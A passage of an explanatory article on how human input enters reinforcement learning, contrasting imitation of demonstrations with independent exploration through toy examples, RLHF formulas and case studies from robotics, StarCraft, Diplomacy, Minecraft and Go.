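# Imitating human advice versus exploring alone in reinforcement learning from human feedback

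## How human input enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. In the simplest case, people supply only the scoring rule, but often they also show the agent how to do the task, tell it what to do next, or judge what it has just done. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score itself comes from human judgements. RLHF is best known for its use in training language models, the programs behind chat assistants.

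An agent that people direct closely usually becomes competent sooner, but it tries fewer things that those people did not think of. Researchers disagree about how much guidance to give. Some hold that agents cannot learn hard tasks without it, some that it limits what an agent can find, and some value closeness to human behaviour as a safeguard in its own right.

### A robot and a box

An experiment in *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* illustrates the main terms. Thomaz and Breazeal let a robot called Leonardo play with a toy box, which it could press, slide left or right, or flip with its hand. Pressing the box switched its colour between red and green. Sliding it to the right opened the lid, but only while the box was green. Leonardo did not know these effects at the start.

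Suppose the box is red and closed and the aim is to open it. The situation (colour and lid) is the *state*. The *policy*, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *reward* is 1 when the lid opens and 0 otherwise, which is also how Leonardo scored its progress towards a goal. A press in the first state earns nothing by itself, yet it is the right move, so the agent needs a measure that looks further ahead than the next reward. This measure is the *Q-value*, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards:

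$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V is the expected total reward from that state on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9 and the agent acts as well as possible from the second step on, sliding right is worth 1 when the box is green. When the box is red, pressing is worth 0.9 because the reward comes one step later. Sliding right on a red box is worth 0.81 because nothing happens and the agent loses a turn.

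An agent that knew these numbers would pick the action with the largest. Leonardo had to find them by *exploration*, trying actions whose results it did not yet know. Agents commonly explore by taking the action with the highest estimated Q-value most of the time and a random one occasionally. Before the first success, the estimates give no direction, so such an agent is in effect choosing at random. With four equally likely actions, it needs 12 actions on average to open the lid for the first time, though two would suffice. Twelve actions are manageable for a toy box, but the number grows quickly with the length of the required sequence, and much of the dispute over human input is about this growth.

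### Two training aims

People can train a policy with adjustable parameters θ towards either of two aims, which *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) sets side by side for language models. *Imitation learning* starts from a set D of recorded states and the actions that a teacher took in them. It makes those actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

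Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\theta}}\,[R(\tau)]$$

where τ is a whole attempt at the task and R(τ) its total reward. The two formulas draw on different data. In the first, the actions come from the teacher. In the second they come from the policy itself, as the subscript on the expectation indicates.

Imitation and reinforcement learning treat a teacher's bad habits differently. Suppose the teacher always flips the box needlessly before pressing it. The recordings then contain both a flip and a press in the same state, red and closed, and the policy that fits them best gives each action a probability of one half. The first formula does not measure whether an action achieves anything. Reinforcement learning would shift probability from the flip to the press, because in that state a flip is worth 0.81 and a press 0.9.

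*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), describes the classic algorithm REINFORCE, which raises the log-probability of each action the agent took in proportion to the reward that followed. The imitation update has almost the same form, but it uses the teacher's actions instead of the agent's and a constant weight instead of the reward. REINFORCE therefore trains an agent to imitate itself, especially its successes, so an agent that never happens to succeed has no successes to imitate.

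The two aims also differ in how often they provide a signal. Imitation gives one at every step. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that in language model training, reinforcement learning often gives a single pass or fail at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of steps. On a naive count, this conveys very little information per step, and the essay starts from the puzzle of why it works anyway.

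### From a reward alone to a full demonstration

A person can intervene in a range of ways between these aims, which Najar and Chetouani arrange on an "exploration-control spectrum". At one end the agent learns almost everything by its own trials, and at the other the teacher controls nearly all of the learning. Thomaz and Breazeal had already described a "guidance-exploration spectrum" and complained that most systems sat at one fixed point on it. Najar and Chetouani credit a 2008 paper by the same two researchers, but changed the label because their survey uses "guidance" for one particular form of advice.

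When people supply only a reward function, they define success and the agent must discover every action that leads to it. The reward function is still human input, and it is hard to get right. Najar and Chetouani note that a designer can rarely anticipate every aspect of a task when writing one. They add that unaided exploration is slow and, for a physical robot, sometimes dangerous.

With **evaluative feedback**, the teacher watches the agent and responds with "good" or "bad", a number, or a ranking of several attempts. The agent still has to find the right action itself, but it can stop searching once the teacher approves. If the teacher judges every action correctly and the agent never repeats a mistake in the same state, the average for the toy box falls from 12 actions to 5.5. Najar and Chetouani report that when people can only give evaluations, they also use them to steer what the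 agent does next, which impairs learning because the algorithm treats the feedback as a judgment of past actions.

**Corrections.** The teacher waits for the agent to make a mistake, then names the better action. The agent must still act first, but it no longer has to try the alternatives one by one, so the average drops to just under four. Najar and Chetouani describe a correction as telling the agent the correct action. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it more loosely, as a change that improves the attempt. An improved attempt may still be far from the best one, which the agent would then have to find itself.

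**Guidance that narrows the options.** Before the agent acts, the teacher tells it to "press it or slide it to the right". The agent must find out which option works in which state. If it chooses between the two at random, it needs six actions on average, more than with either kind of feedback above. The order of the spectrum is therefore rough. A hint that leaves two of four options is weak guidance, and a teacher who then says nothing more helps less than one who corrects every error.

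Guidance of this kind usually changes only what the agent tries. The agent carries out the suggestion and learns from the result, without assuming that the suggestion was correct. Leonardo worked this way, and treated a human request as a suggestion that it might skip to practise something else. Thomaz and Breazeal compared the first 50 actions of two sessions. Alone, the robot formed goals for all four conditions of the box (open, closed, red, green), but tied each goal to the box's location. With a person who made occasional suggestions and moved the box about, it also learned that opening the box and turning it red did not depend on location. Five of the six goals it formed in that session came from changes produced by suggested actions. With only one session of each kind, the comparison illustrates the effect of guidance but is weak evidence for it.

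**Instructions.** An instruction is guidance that narrows the agent's options to one. For example, a teacher can tell the agent to "press" and then "slide right", which opens the lid in two actions. The agent must still learn when the same instruction would apply again. A general rule, such as "if the box is red, press it", specifies this too, but the teacher must understand the box well enough to write it. The level of the instruction also matters, since "open the box" leaves the agent to work out the whole sequence. Engineers can feed an instruction into the reward, the value estimates or the policy, and the choice affects how strictly the agent follows it.

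In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task, often by moving the robot's own arm. Najar and Chetouani distinguish demonstration from advice because the teacher controls the execution as well as the learning. An agent that aims to imitate has nothing left to discover in the recorded states, but it has no example to follow in other states. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that has learned to merge by copying its owner. When the car meets an aggressive driver unlike any in the recordings, doing what the owner did causes an accident.

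People move between these forms when they teach. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), a study of how humans decide to teach robots, found that the signals people use intuitively include evaluation, corrective advice and demonstration. It also treats not intervening as a teaching choice, which people make to foster the robot's independence or to test what it has learned.

### The same spectrum in language-model training

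A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains how this fits the terms in the toy box. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The reward often arrives only when the answer is complete. Before the steps described here, developers pretrain the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it written by people, so the model starts out as an imitator.

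The first step of the usual recipe is *supervised fine-tuning*, which is imitation learning under another name. Teachers supply good answers to a set of prompts. Training then raises the probability of each answer token by token, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets out for expert solutions to physics problems:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi_{\theta}(w_k \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

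where x is the prompt and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the expert's solution, in order. This step lies at the demonstration end of the spectrum. The teacher need not be a person, since a stronger model can also write the answers.

In the second step people compare. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a *reward model* r to predict their choices:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

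If the first answer scores one point above the second, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%. Preference feedback is evaluative and belongs near the exploration end, because nobody tells the model what the ideal answer would have been. It is also the dominant form in practice. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on human feedback and notes that many people now use "RLHF" to mean only learning from preferences.

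The third step is reinforcement learning proper. The model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the scores up, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta}}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

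The *reference model* π_ref is the model this step starts from, normally produced by supervised fine-tuning. The *KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty* grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's, and β sets its strength. If the reference model gave an answer a probability of one in a thousand and the trained model now gives that answer every time, the penalty for the prompt is β × 6.9, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. If the reference model's probability had been one in a million, the penalty would be twice as large.

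This step's place on the spectrum between imitation and exploration therefore depends on β, the weight of the penalty. The reward model only scores answers, so the model being trained must find good ones itself. The penalty pushes it towards a policy learned from demonstrations. With a very large β, the model barely departs from that policy, and with β at zero, only the reward model's scores guide training.

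In a newer variant, developers replace the reward model with a *verifiable reward*, in which a program checks whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and nobody judges the individual attempts. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports on a model for command-line work. Its developers fine-tune the model on more than 290 billion tokens in two stages, then outline a reinforcement learning stage that rewards verifiable task completion. This stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that do better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the task, a limitation GRPO shares with REINFORCE. The outlined stage also excludes failures that the policy didn't cause, such as those from a broken test environment.

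On the spectrum from imitation to exploration, a verifiable reward is at the far exploration end, close to a reward given only for opening the box. But the model has already been trained to imitate billions of tokens of text, and its early attempts are variations on what it has imitated.

### How much input, and how specific

Human input can be large in amount but low in specificity, or the reverse. The *amount* is the number of signals people give, or the hours they spend giving them. The *specificity* is how far each signal narrows the behaviours open to the agent. A large amount of input does not guarantee tight human control, because each signal may rule out few behaviours.

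In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Someone who compares two attempts chooses one of the two, while someone who gives a demonstration implicitly chooses one path out of all those they could have taken. In their example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. If a person compares a path over the rug with one around it, and both reach the goal, choosing the second shows that the person wants the robot off the rug but reveals nothing about the goal. Demonstrating the path around the rug rules out more, because the person also passed over paths that stop short of the goal and paths that graze the rug's edge.

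The information in human input can be roughly measured in bits. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a comparison carries at most one bit, so a thousand comparisons carry at most 1,000 bits, and only if both answers to each were equally likely beforehand. A demonstration consisting of a 500-token written answer would carry about 8,300 bits if every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 were equally likely at each step. The actual figure is lower because a pretrained model can already predict much of the text. But even if the model gave each of the teacher's tokens a probability of one quarter, the demonstration would still carry 1,000 bits, the maximum for the thousand comparisons. All of that information concerns one prompt, whereas the comparisons would normally be spread over hundreds. A model can learn a general tendency from them, such as brevity, but they leave the wording of any particular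 answer open.

Experiments support this, with limits. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) had simulated users teach a reward function in four control tasks. Fifteen comparisons alone did clearly worse than the same fifteen plus one demonstration, especially when only a few comparisons had been made. No group received only the demonstration, so the result does not show that one demonstration beats fifteen comparisons. In a toy problem in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the learner gained more information from demonstrations when the simulated person chose reliably, but more from comparisons when the person often chose badly. A demonstration is a free choice among many options, which gives a careless teacher more room for error.

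The order of the signals also seems to matter. Jeon and colleagues let a program select the type of feedback expected to be most informative, and it chose demonstrations early on and comparisons later. Bıyık and colleagues prove a related result for their own method, which uses demonstrations to learn roughly what a person wants and comparisons to fill in the detail. The standard way to train language models follows the same order.

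Both of these papers, however, treat a demonstration as evidence about the reward instead of something to imitate, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning. The agent then works out its own way of earning that reward. How specific the input is therefore depends partly on how the learner uses it. An agent that imitates the teacher with the pointless flip will flip half the time before it presses, while one that infers from the same recording only that the person wanted the lid open can leave the flip out.

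## The case for human guidance

The argument for guidance has two parts. First, an agent that explores alone may need more attempts than is practical before it first succeeds. Second, when a task depends on human conventions, an agent can learn to play superbly with copies of itself and still be a poor partner for people, however long it practises.

### The cost of the first success

Leonardo's toy box took two correct actions to open. Now take a task of ten steps with four possible actions at each. Only one sequence works, and the agent gets a reward only after completing all of it. An agent that chooses at random completes it with probability

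$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average to succeed once. Suppose a teacher rules out two of the wrong actions at every step. Two options remain each time, and the average falls to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. It falls to the same number if the teacher reveals five of the ten steps outright and says nothing about the rest, because 4⁵ is also 1,024.

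In general, the average number of attempts is the product of the number of options left at each step, so halving the options at any one step halves the average. The unguided search requires 20 bits of information, and each of these two kinds of help supplies ten. Even a little correct guidance therefore saves many attempts. Revealing a single step removes three quarters of them.

On a physical robot, the difference determines whether the task is learnable. Suay (2016), in a thesis on teaching robots, reports that a small humanoid averaged 9.8 seconds per action while sorting objects. At that speed, a million ten-step attempts would take more than three years, and 1,024 would take about 28 hours.

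The calculation depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent gets no partial reward. If it also received a reward after the fifth correct step, it would find the first half in 1,024 attempts on average and, once it had learned to repeat that half, the second in another 1,024. The total is 2,048 attempts instead of more than a million, because the attempts for each half are added rather than multiplied. A designer who adds such a reward gives the agent human help without specifying any actions.

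Another assumption is that the agent starts with no relevant experience and that what it learns in one state doesn't help it in others. An experienced agent that already picks the right action 80% of the time at each step would complete the sequence about once in nine attempts. At 30% per step, it would need roughly 169,000 attempts. A pretrained language model may be in either position, depending on how closely the task resembles its training text. The calculation also assumes that only one sequence works. If a thousand did, random play would find one of them in about 1,050 attempts.

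Real tasks meet these assumptions to different degrees, and the raw numbers can be misleading, as in the board game Diplomacy. Players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and all issue their orders at the same time. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders in one turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position from the two-player version in which exactly two combinations would dislodge a key enemy unit. Random choice finds one of them about once in a million tries, so this single turn takes about as many tries as the whole ten-step task.

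Yet their agent, DORA, learned this version without any human games or intermediate rewards, and beat top human players. Its average score over 26 games was 78% after a correction for luck. DORA used a network to estimate how good each position was, so it could judge a set of orders without waiting for the game to end. It also looked for new orders by taking a combination that already looked good and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. Agents trained without this kind of search reached a rating of 927. Searching at random among all legal orders raised the rating to 956, and searching near good orders raised it to 1,023. Variations on a good move are far more likely to be good than random moves, and an agent can exploit that without anyone telling it how to play.

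Guidance should therefore matter most where success is rare and nothing points towards it. Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Exploiting Social Partners in Robot Learning* by varying how rare success was. A simulated robot had to learn which of 24 objects made a sound, and which of 24 ways of handling them produced it. It could try only 28 of the 576 combinations. Some learners explored alone, while others were drawn by a second robot's behaviour towards particular objects, actions or both.

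Learning from the partner usually worked better, especially when sounds were rare. When sounds were common, robots exploring alone, either at random or by seeking novelty, did about as well, and with twice as many tries they could predict 90 to 100% of the sound-making combinations. In the hardest setting, only one combination made a sound. Even 116 tries were often too few for a robot alone, and choosing at random would find the combination in that many tries only about 18% of the time.

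The partner helped only with what its behaviour revealed. When the learner attended to objects its partner had used to make sounds, its results hardly depended on how rare such objects were, but they still depended heavily on how rare the right actions were. Similarly, in the ten-step task, a learner shown five steps must still find the other five by exploring. The partner was a scripted robot that mostly shared the learner's goal. As Cakmak and colleagues note, blindly imitating a partner that acts at random is no better than exploring at random.

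### What people do when they teach

Thomaz and Breazeal observed that people tend to use rewards to steer an agent. They saw this in Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a player trains an agent to bake a cake. The kitchen has a shelf, a table, an oven and five objects (Thomaz, 2006, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*). The player moves a bar up to reward the agent or down to punish it, and can attach the reward to a particular object.

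Of the 18 players in the experiment, 15 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was on the shelf. The agent had achieved nothing with it there, so Thomaz took these rewards to mean "pick this up next". This is an inference about what the players intended, but it fits the finding that many players' object rewards rarely concerned the object the agent had just handled.

Sophie learned by Q-learning, so a hint given as a reward r changed the value of the action just taken:

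$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Suay later used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75, with every action starting at 0.5. Suppose that under these settings the agent turns away from the shelf, and the player gives it a reward of 1 in the hope that it will fetch the bowl. The value of turning away rises from 0.5 to 0.76, while fetching the bowl stays at 0.5. The next time the agent is in that situation, it will probably turn away again.

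Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players a separate channel for guidance. Right-clicking an object directed the agent's attention to it and limited the next choice to actions involving that object, while the reward bar kept its original purpose. An expert trained 20 agents, with and without guidance, following a strict protocol designed to get the best result in each condition. Non-expert players also trained the agent both ways. Suay reports that guidance reduced the number of training trials by an average of 30% for experts and 49% for non-experts. The experts may have gained less because they already used the reward bar in the way the algorithm was designed for.

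About 200 people took part in follow-up studies with modified versions of the game. In one version, the agent looked at the objects it might use before it acted. Players then gave more guidance when it had many actions to choose from and less when it had few. This fits the arithmetic, which suggests that hints are more valuable when the agent has more choices.

If guidance works by shrinking the search, it should help more in larger tasks. Suay and Chernova (2011) tested this in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* with a Nao humanoid robot that learned to sort magnetic objects into two cups. The robot had eleven actions, and each guidance message narrowed them to between two and five. The small version of the task described each object with one feature and had 360 possible states, while the large version used four features and had 6,480. The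 robot received human rewards after its actions both with and without guidance, so the comparison shows what guidance adds to evaluative feedback.

| Average of three trials | 360 states: without → with guidance | 6,480 states: without → with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 18 → 14 (−22%) | 55 → 31 (−44%) |
| Actions taken | 135 → 82 (−39%) | 367 → 201 (−45%) |
| States discovered | 22 → 11 (−48%) | 69 → 43 (−38%) |

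In the larger task, the saving in time doubled and the saving in actions grew slightly, but the saving in states discovered shrank. (The text of Suay's thesis gives the time saving in the small task as 28%, which does not match the averages in its table.) Each condition had three trials and Suay was the only trainer, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

The unguided results also show that the robot needed less exploration than the number of possible states suggests. The large task had 18 times as many states as the small one but took only about three times as long to learn. Without guidance, the robot visited only 69 of the large task's 6,480 states before it could sort the objects, presumably because the trainer's rewards kept it from wandering far.

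### Two games that seemed to need human data

The best-known large-scale evidence for using human data comes from StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight. In 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar, an agent that reached the game's highest league. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and took thousands of actions per game, and its main reward came only from winning or losing.

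Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why random exploration fails in this game. For example, an agent may have learned to fight well with ground units when aircraft would work better. To discover this, it would have to build aircraft and learn to fly them well, which takes a precise series of actions over thousands of steps. Its first clumsy attempts lose games, so reinforcement learning pushes it back to ground units.

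DeepMind used human games to get round this. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, which put it above 84% of human players. It then improved by playing against a large league of other versions of itself, and finished above 99.8%. During this second stage, a KL penalty still kept the agent close to the policy it had learned by imitation, and extra rewards encouraged it to follow strategies from human games, such as the order in which a player constructed the first 20 buildings and units.

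DeepMind measured what each use of the data contributed by training simpler versions of the agent and comparing their Elo ratings, where a higher rating means a stronger player.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the lasting KL penalty | 1,400 |
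| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The game's "Very Easy" computer opponent rates 418 on this scale. The agent trained without human data was weaker than that, and far weaker than an agent that only imitated humans. These tests used one map and one match-up, with at most 10¹⁰ training steps. This method made almost no progress from scratch within that limit, but a different method might have done better.

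Minecraft shows the risk of reading more into such a result. To obtain a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools, roughly in that order. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) used human play to train an agent for this task. Its developers paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements, then used the recordings to train a model to infer the actions in about 70,000 hours of online video. The agent learned to imitate those actions, then improved through reinforcement learning. When the developers started reinforcement learning from an untrained network, it earned almost no reward. In 2022, this result looked much like AlphaStar's.

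In 2025, *Nature* published DreamerV3, an algorithm that obtained diamonds in Minecraft without training on human gameplay. It learns to predict the results of its actions and trains on those predictions, which lets it learn more from each hour of play. Its success shows that a task may not need human examples even if every earlier attempt without them failed.

The agent still had human help, however. DreamerV3's designers gave it a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. They also simplified the controls and made blocks easier to break, so the two agents did not face quite the same task. As in the ten-step example, intermediate rewards turn one enormous search into several smaller ones. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the developers of an agent for Dota 2, another very complex game, relied on rewards carefully designed by experts, whereas the StarCraft agent's developers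 used human games.

Human examples, milestone rewards and a fast, exact simulator, which DORA had, can each make exploration more practical. Which is easiest to provide depends on the task. Recordings of human play are plentiful for popular games, and a designer can list milestones for obtaining a diamond in Minecraft but may not be able to for a mathematical proof. A robot that needs ten seconds per action can only practise slowly unless someone builds a good simulator, so the argument that exploring alone takes too long is as strong for that robot as it was before DreamerV3.

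### When people are part of the task

More efficient exploration would not help with tasks where the right choice depends on human conventions. For example, two allies who must coordinate an attack without talking could have the northern army attack and the southern one support it, or the reverse. Both plans work equally well if both players choose the same one. An agent that practises with copies of itself will settle on one plan, but it cannot find out which one people use. With ten such arbitrary choices, it would match the human convention on all of them once in 1,024 times. In the ten-step task, the agent eventually receives a reward for finding the right sequence. But an agent practising coordination with its copies earns full reward whichever conventions it adopts, so it cannot learn from the reward that people use different ones.

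*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that self-play without human data has worked very well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, Go and poker. In those games, a sufficiently good strategy is safe against any opponent. In games that involve cooperation, self-play doesn't guarantee good results with people, even with unlimited computing power. For example, if the players can talk, agents that learn from scratch will almost certainly not end up speaking English.

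The full game of Diplomacy has seven players, who must form temporary alliances to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't send messages, so they have to coordinate only through their moves. To support an ally's attack, a player must name the exact attack the ally makes, so misjudging the ally's habits wastes the turn. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on this version, again without human data, and tested it against SearchBot, a strong program built on human games. If all seven players are equally good, each scores 14.3% on average.

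One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, slightly below an equal share, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. These results are what one would expect if the two programs had settled on different conventions. The researchers also trained DORA a second time, using the same method but a different random start. A single copy from either run, placed among six from the other, scored between 3% and 8%. Copies from the two runs couldn't work with each other even though they were trained the same way, which makes it hard to blame the low scores on poor play.

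The researchers also trained an agent that began by imitating human games and then improved through self-play. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, so it had become much better than they were at their own style of play. It scored only 3.2% against six DORAs. In the best version of this agent, the network that proposed moves during training games stayed fixed after imitation, and the agent learned only to choose better among those proposals.

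All of these opponents were programs, including SearchBot, which is only a stand-in for human players. The 2022 work on human-regularized learning tested its agent, Diplodocus, in 200 games with people, including experts. Diplodocus combined self-play with a method that keeps its play close to a model of human moves, and it performs well with humans, according to the paper. Cicero, which Meta presented in the same year, plays the version of Diplomacy with free negotiation in English. It learned to negotiate from the messages in human games, and self-play could hardly have taught it English.

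In these cases, unlike in StarCraft, the agent uses human data to learn who its partners are and what they will understand, which is part of the task. The argument therefore does not extend to every task. In two-player Diplomacy, where there are no allies to coordinate with, DORA beat the best human players without using human games.

### How long guidance is useful

The calculation of how much exploration an agent needs applies only to the first success. Once the agent has found the correct ten-step sequence, it can repeat it and learn from it, so the calculation is no reason to keep giving hints. Suay similarly guided and rewarded each of the robot's first 20 actions, then stepped in only when it made a mistake. He also always left the robot more than one action to choose from, because a single option would remove exploration and make the policy only as good as its teacher's decisions.

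In another experiment in Suay's thesis, three people of different skill each demonstrated 20 episodes of a simulated football exercise before an agent began practising on its own. Agents that started with demonstrations could reach a better final level than agents that started without them, whatever the teacher's skill. Other tasks did not require even initial demonstrations. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero began reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning.

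AlphaStar seems to show that human guidance can help throughout training, not only at the start. Reinforcement learning alone, starting from the imitation policy, added just 84 points. Continuing to use human data throughout training added another 520. This is probably because a StarCraft agent has to find a first success many times. An agent that has mastered ground units is still a beginner with aircraft, and it may never try them properly unless training keeps pulling it towards the variety of human play. If so, the agent would need guidance at the start of each new strategy, which could come late in training.

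DeepMind's comparison doesn't show how long the guidance has to last, because it included a permanent penalty and no penalty, but not one that faded as the agent improved. Conventions are a better reason to keep the human data. As long as an agent has to work with people, it needs to know what they expect, and in self-play it can learn that only from the human data. Even so, the Diplomacy agent that kept its human proposals far outplayed the programs whose conventions it shared, so keeping to human conventions did not limit it to those programs' level of play.

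## The case for learning without human examples

DORA beat the best human players of two-player Diplomacy without seeing any human games, although such games helped AlphaStar throughout its training. Some researchers generalize from results like DORA's. They think human examples give an agent a quick start but then limit what it can find, so an agent with a good source of reward and enough practice should eventually do better without them.

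### The argument and its premises

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In 70 years of AI research, he sees the same pattern recurring. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and the breakthrough comes from people who use search and learning with far more computation. His examples include the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 by massive search, and the statistical speech recognisers that overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, methods that improve with more of it eventually overtake those that depend on what their designers know. He therefore wants "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what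 we have discovered".

Sutton's essay is about knowledge that researchers write into programs, rather than examples that programs learn from. He counts modern speech recognisers among the successes, even though they learn from huge collections of human speech. He does not count language models as another success, although they also combine a simple method with a great deal of computation. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

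In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton extend the argument to human examples and human feedback. Their case rests on three premises.

**Imitation learning trains an agent to match human performance.** Its formula gives the best score to a policy that takes each action as often as the teacher did, so a better action that the teacher never took adds nothing to the score. How well the trained agent performs has to be measured, since an agent that learns from many people might outperform each of them. Silver and Sutton claim only that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot" produce superhuman ability across many important tasks.

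**Human judges can reject good ideas that they do not recognise.** Silver and Sutton contrast an expert who reads a cake recipe with a person who eats the cake. If the expert gives three out of ten to a strange recipe that makes an excellent cake, training on that score makes the agent less likely to produce the recipe, so "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". The essay does not measure how often raters make such mistakes. The rate probably depends on the task. A mathematician can often follow a proof that she could not have found, but a doctor cannot tell from reading a treatment plan whether the patient will recover.

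Silver and Sutton accept a person's report on food she has eaten as a *grounded* reward, meaning one that measures what an action led to. They object to judgements that people make before they know the consequences.

**Agents can keep generating experience after useful human data run out.** Silver and Sutton write that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong agent. They argue that an agent's experience keeps growing and becomes more demanding as the agent improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks each step.

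This premise is also empirical, and it holds only where trials are quick and easy to run, as with a proof checker, which needs no laboratory, and unlike a drug trial, which takes months or years. Silver and Sutton themselves say that slow physical experiments may slow AI self-improvement.

They argue that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which an agent that learns only from their writings cannot do.

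Sutton and Silver have both continued to advocate learning without human examples. Sutton made the case in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a talk recorded at a conference held by Amii, a Canadian research institute. Silver left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), an engineer's blog post, the company reportedly raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round.

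### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

The best evidence for the argument comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every line of play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used human games to narrow the search.

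A network first learned from 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. A separate network learned to estimate who would win from a given position.

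During a game, the program, AlphaGo, combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and focuses on moves to which a policy network assigns high probability or that have worked well so far. The network that imitated people guided the search better than its stronger copy did. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

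AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started from random play and learned from no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that looks at a position and produces two outputs: a probability p for each move, and an estimate v of who will win. Before every move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations. How often the search visits each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours stronger moves than the network's own. At the end of the game, z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then minimises

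$$\ell = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

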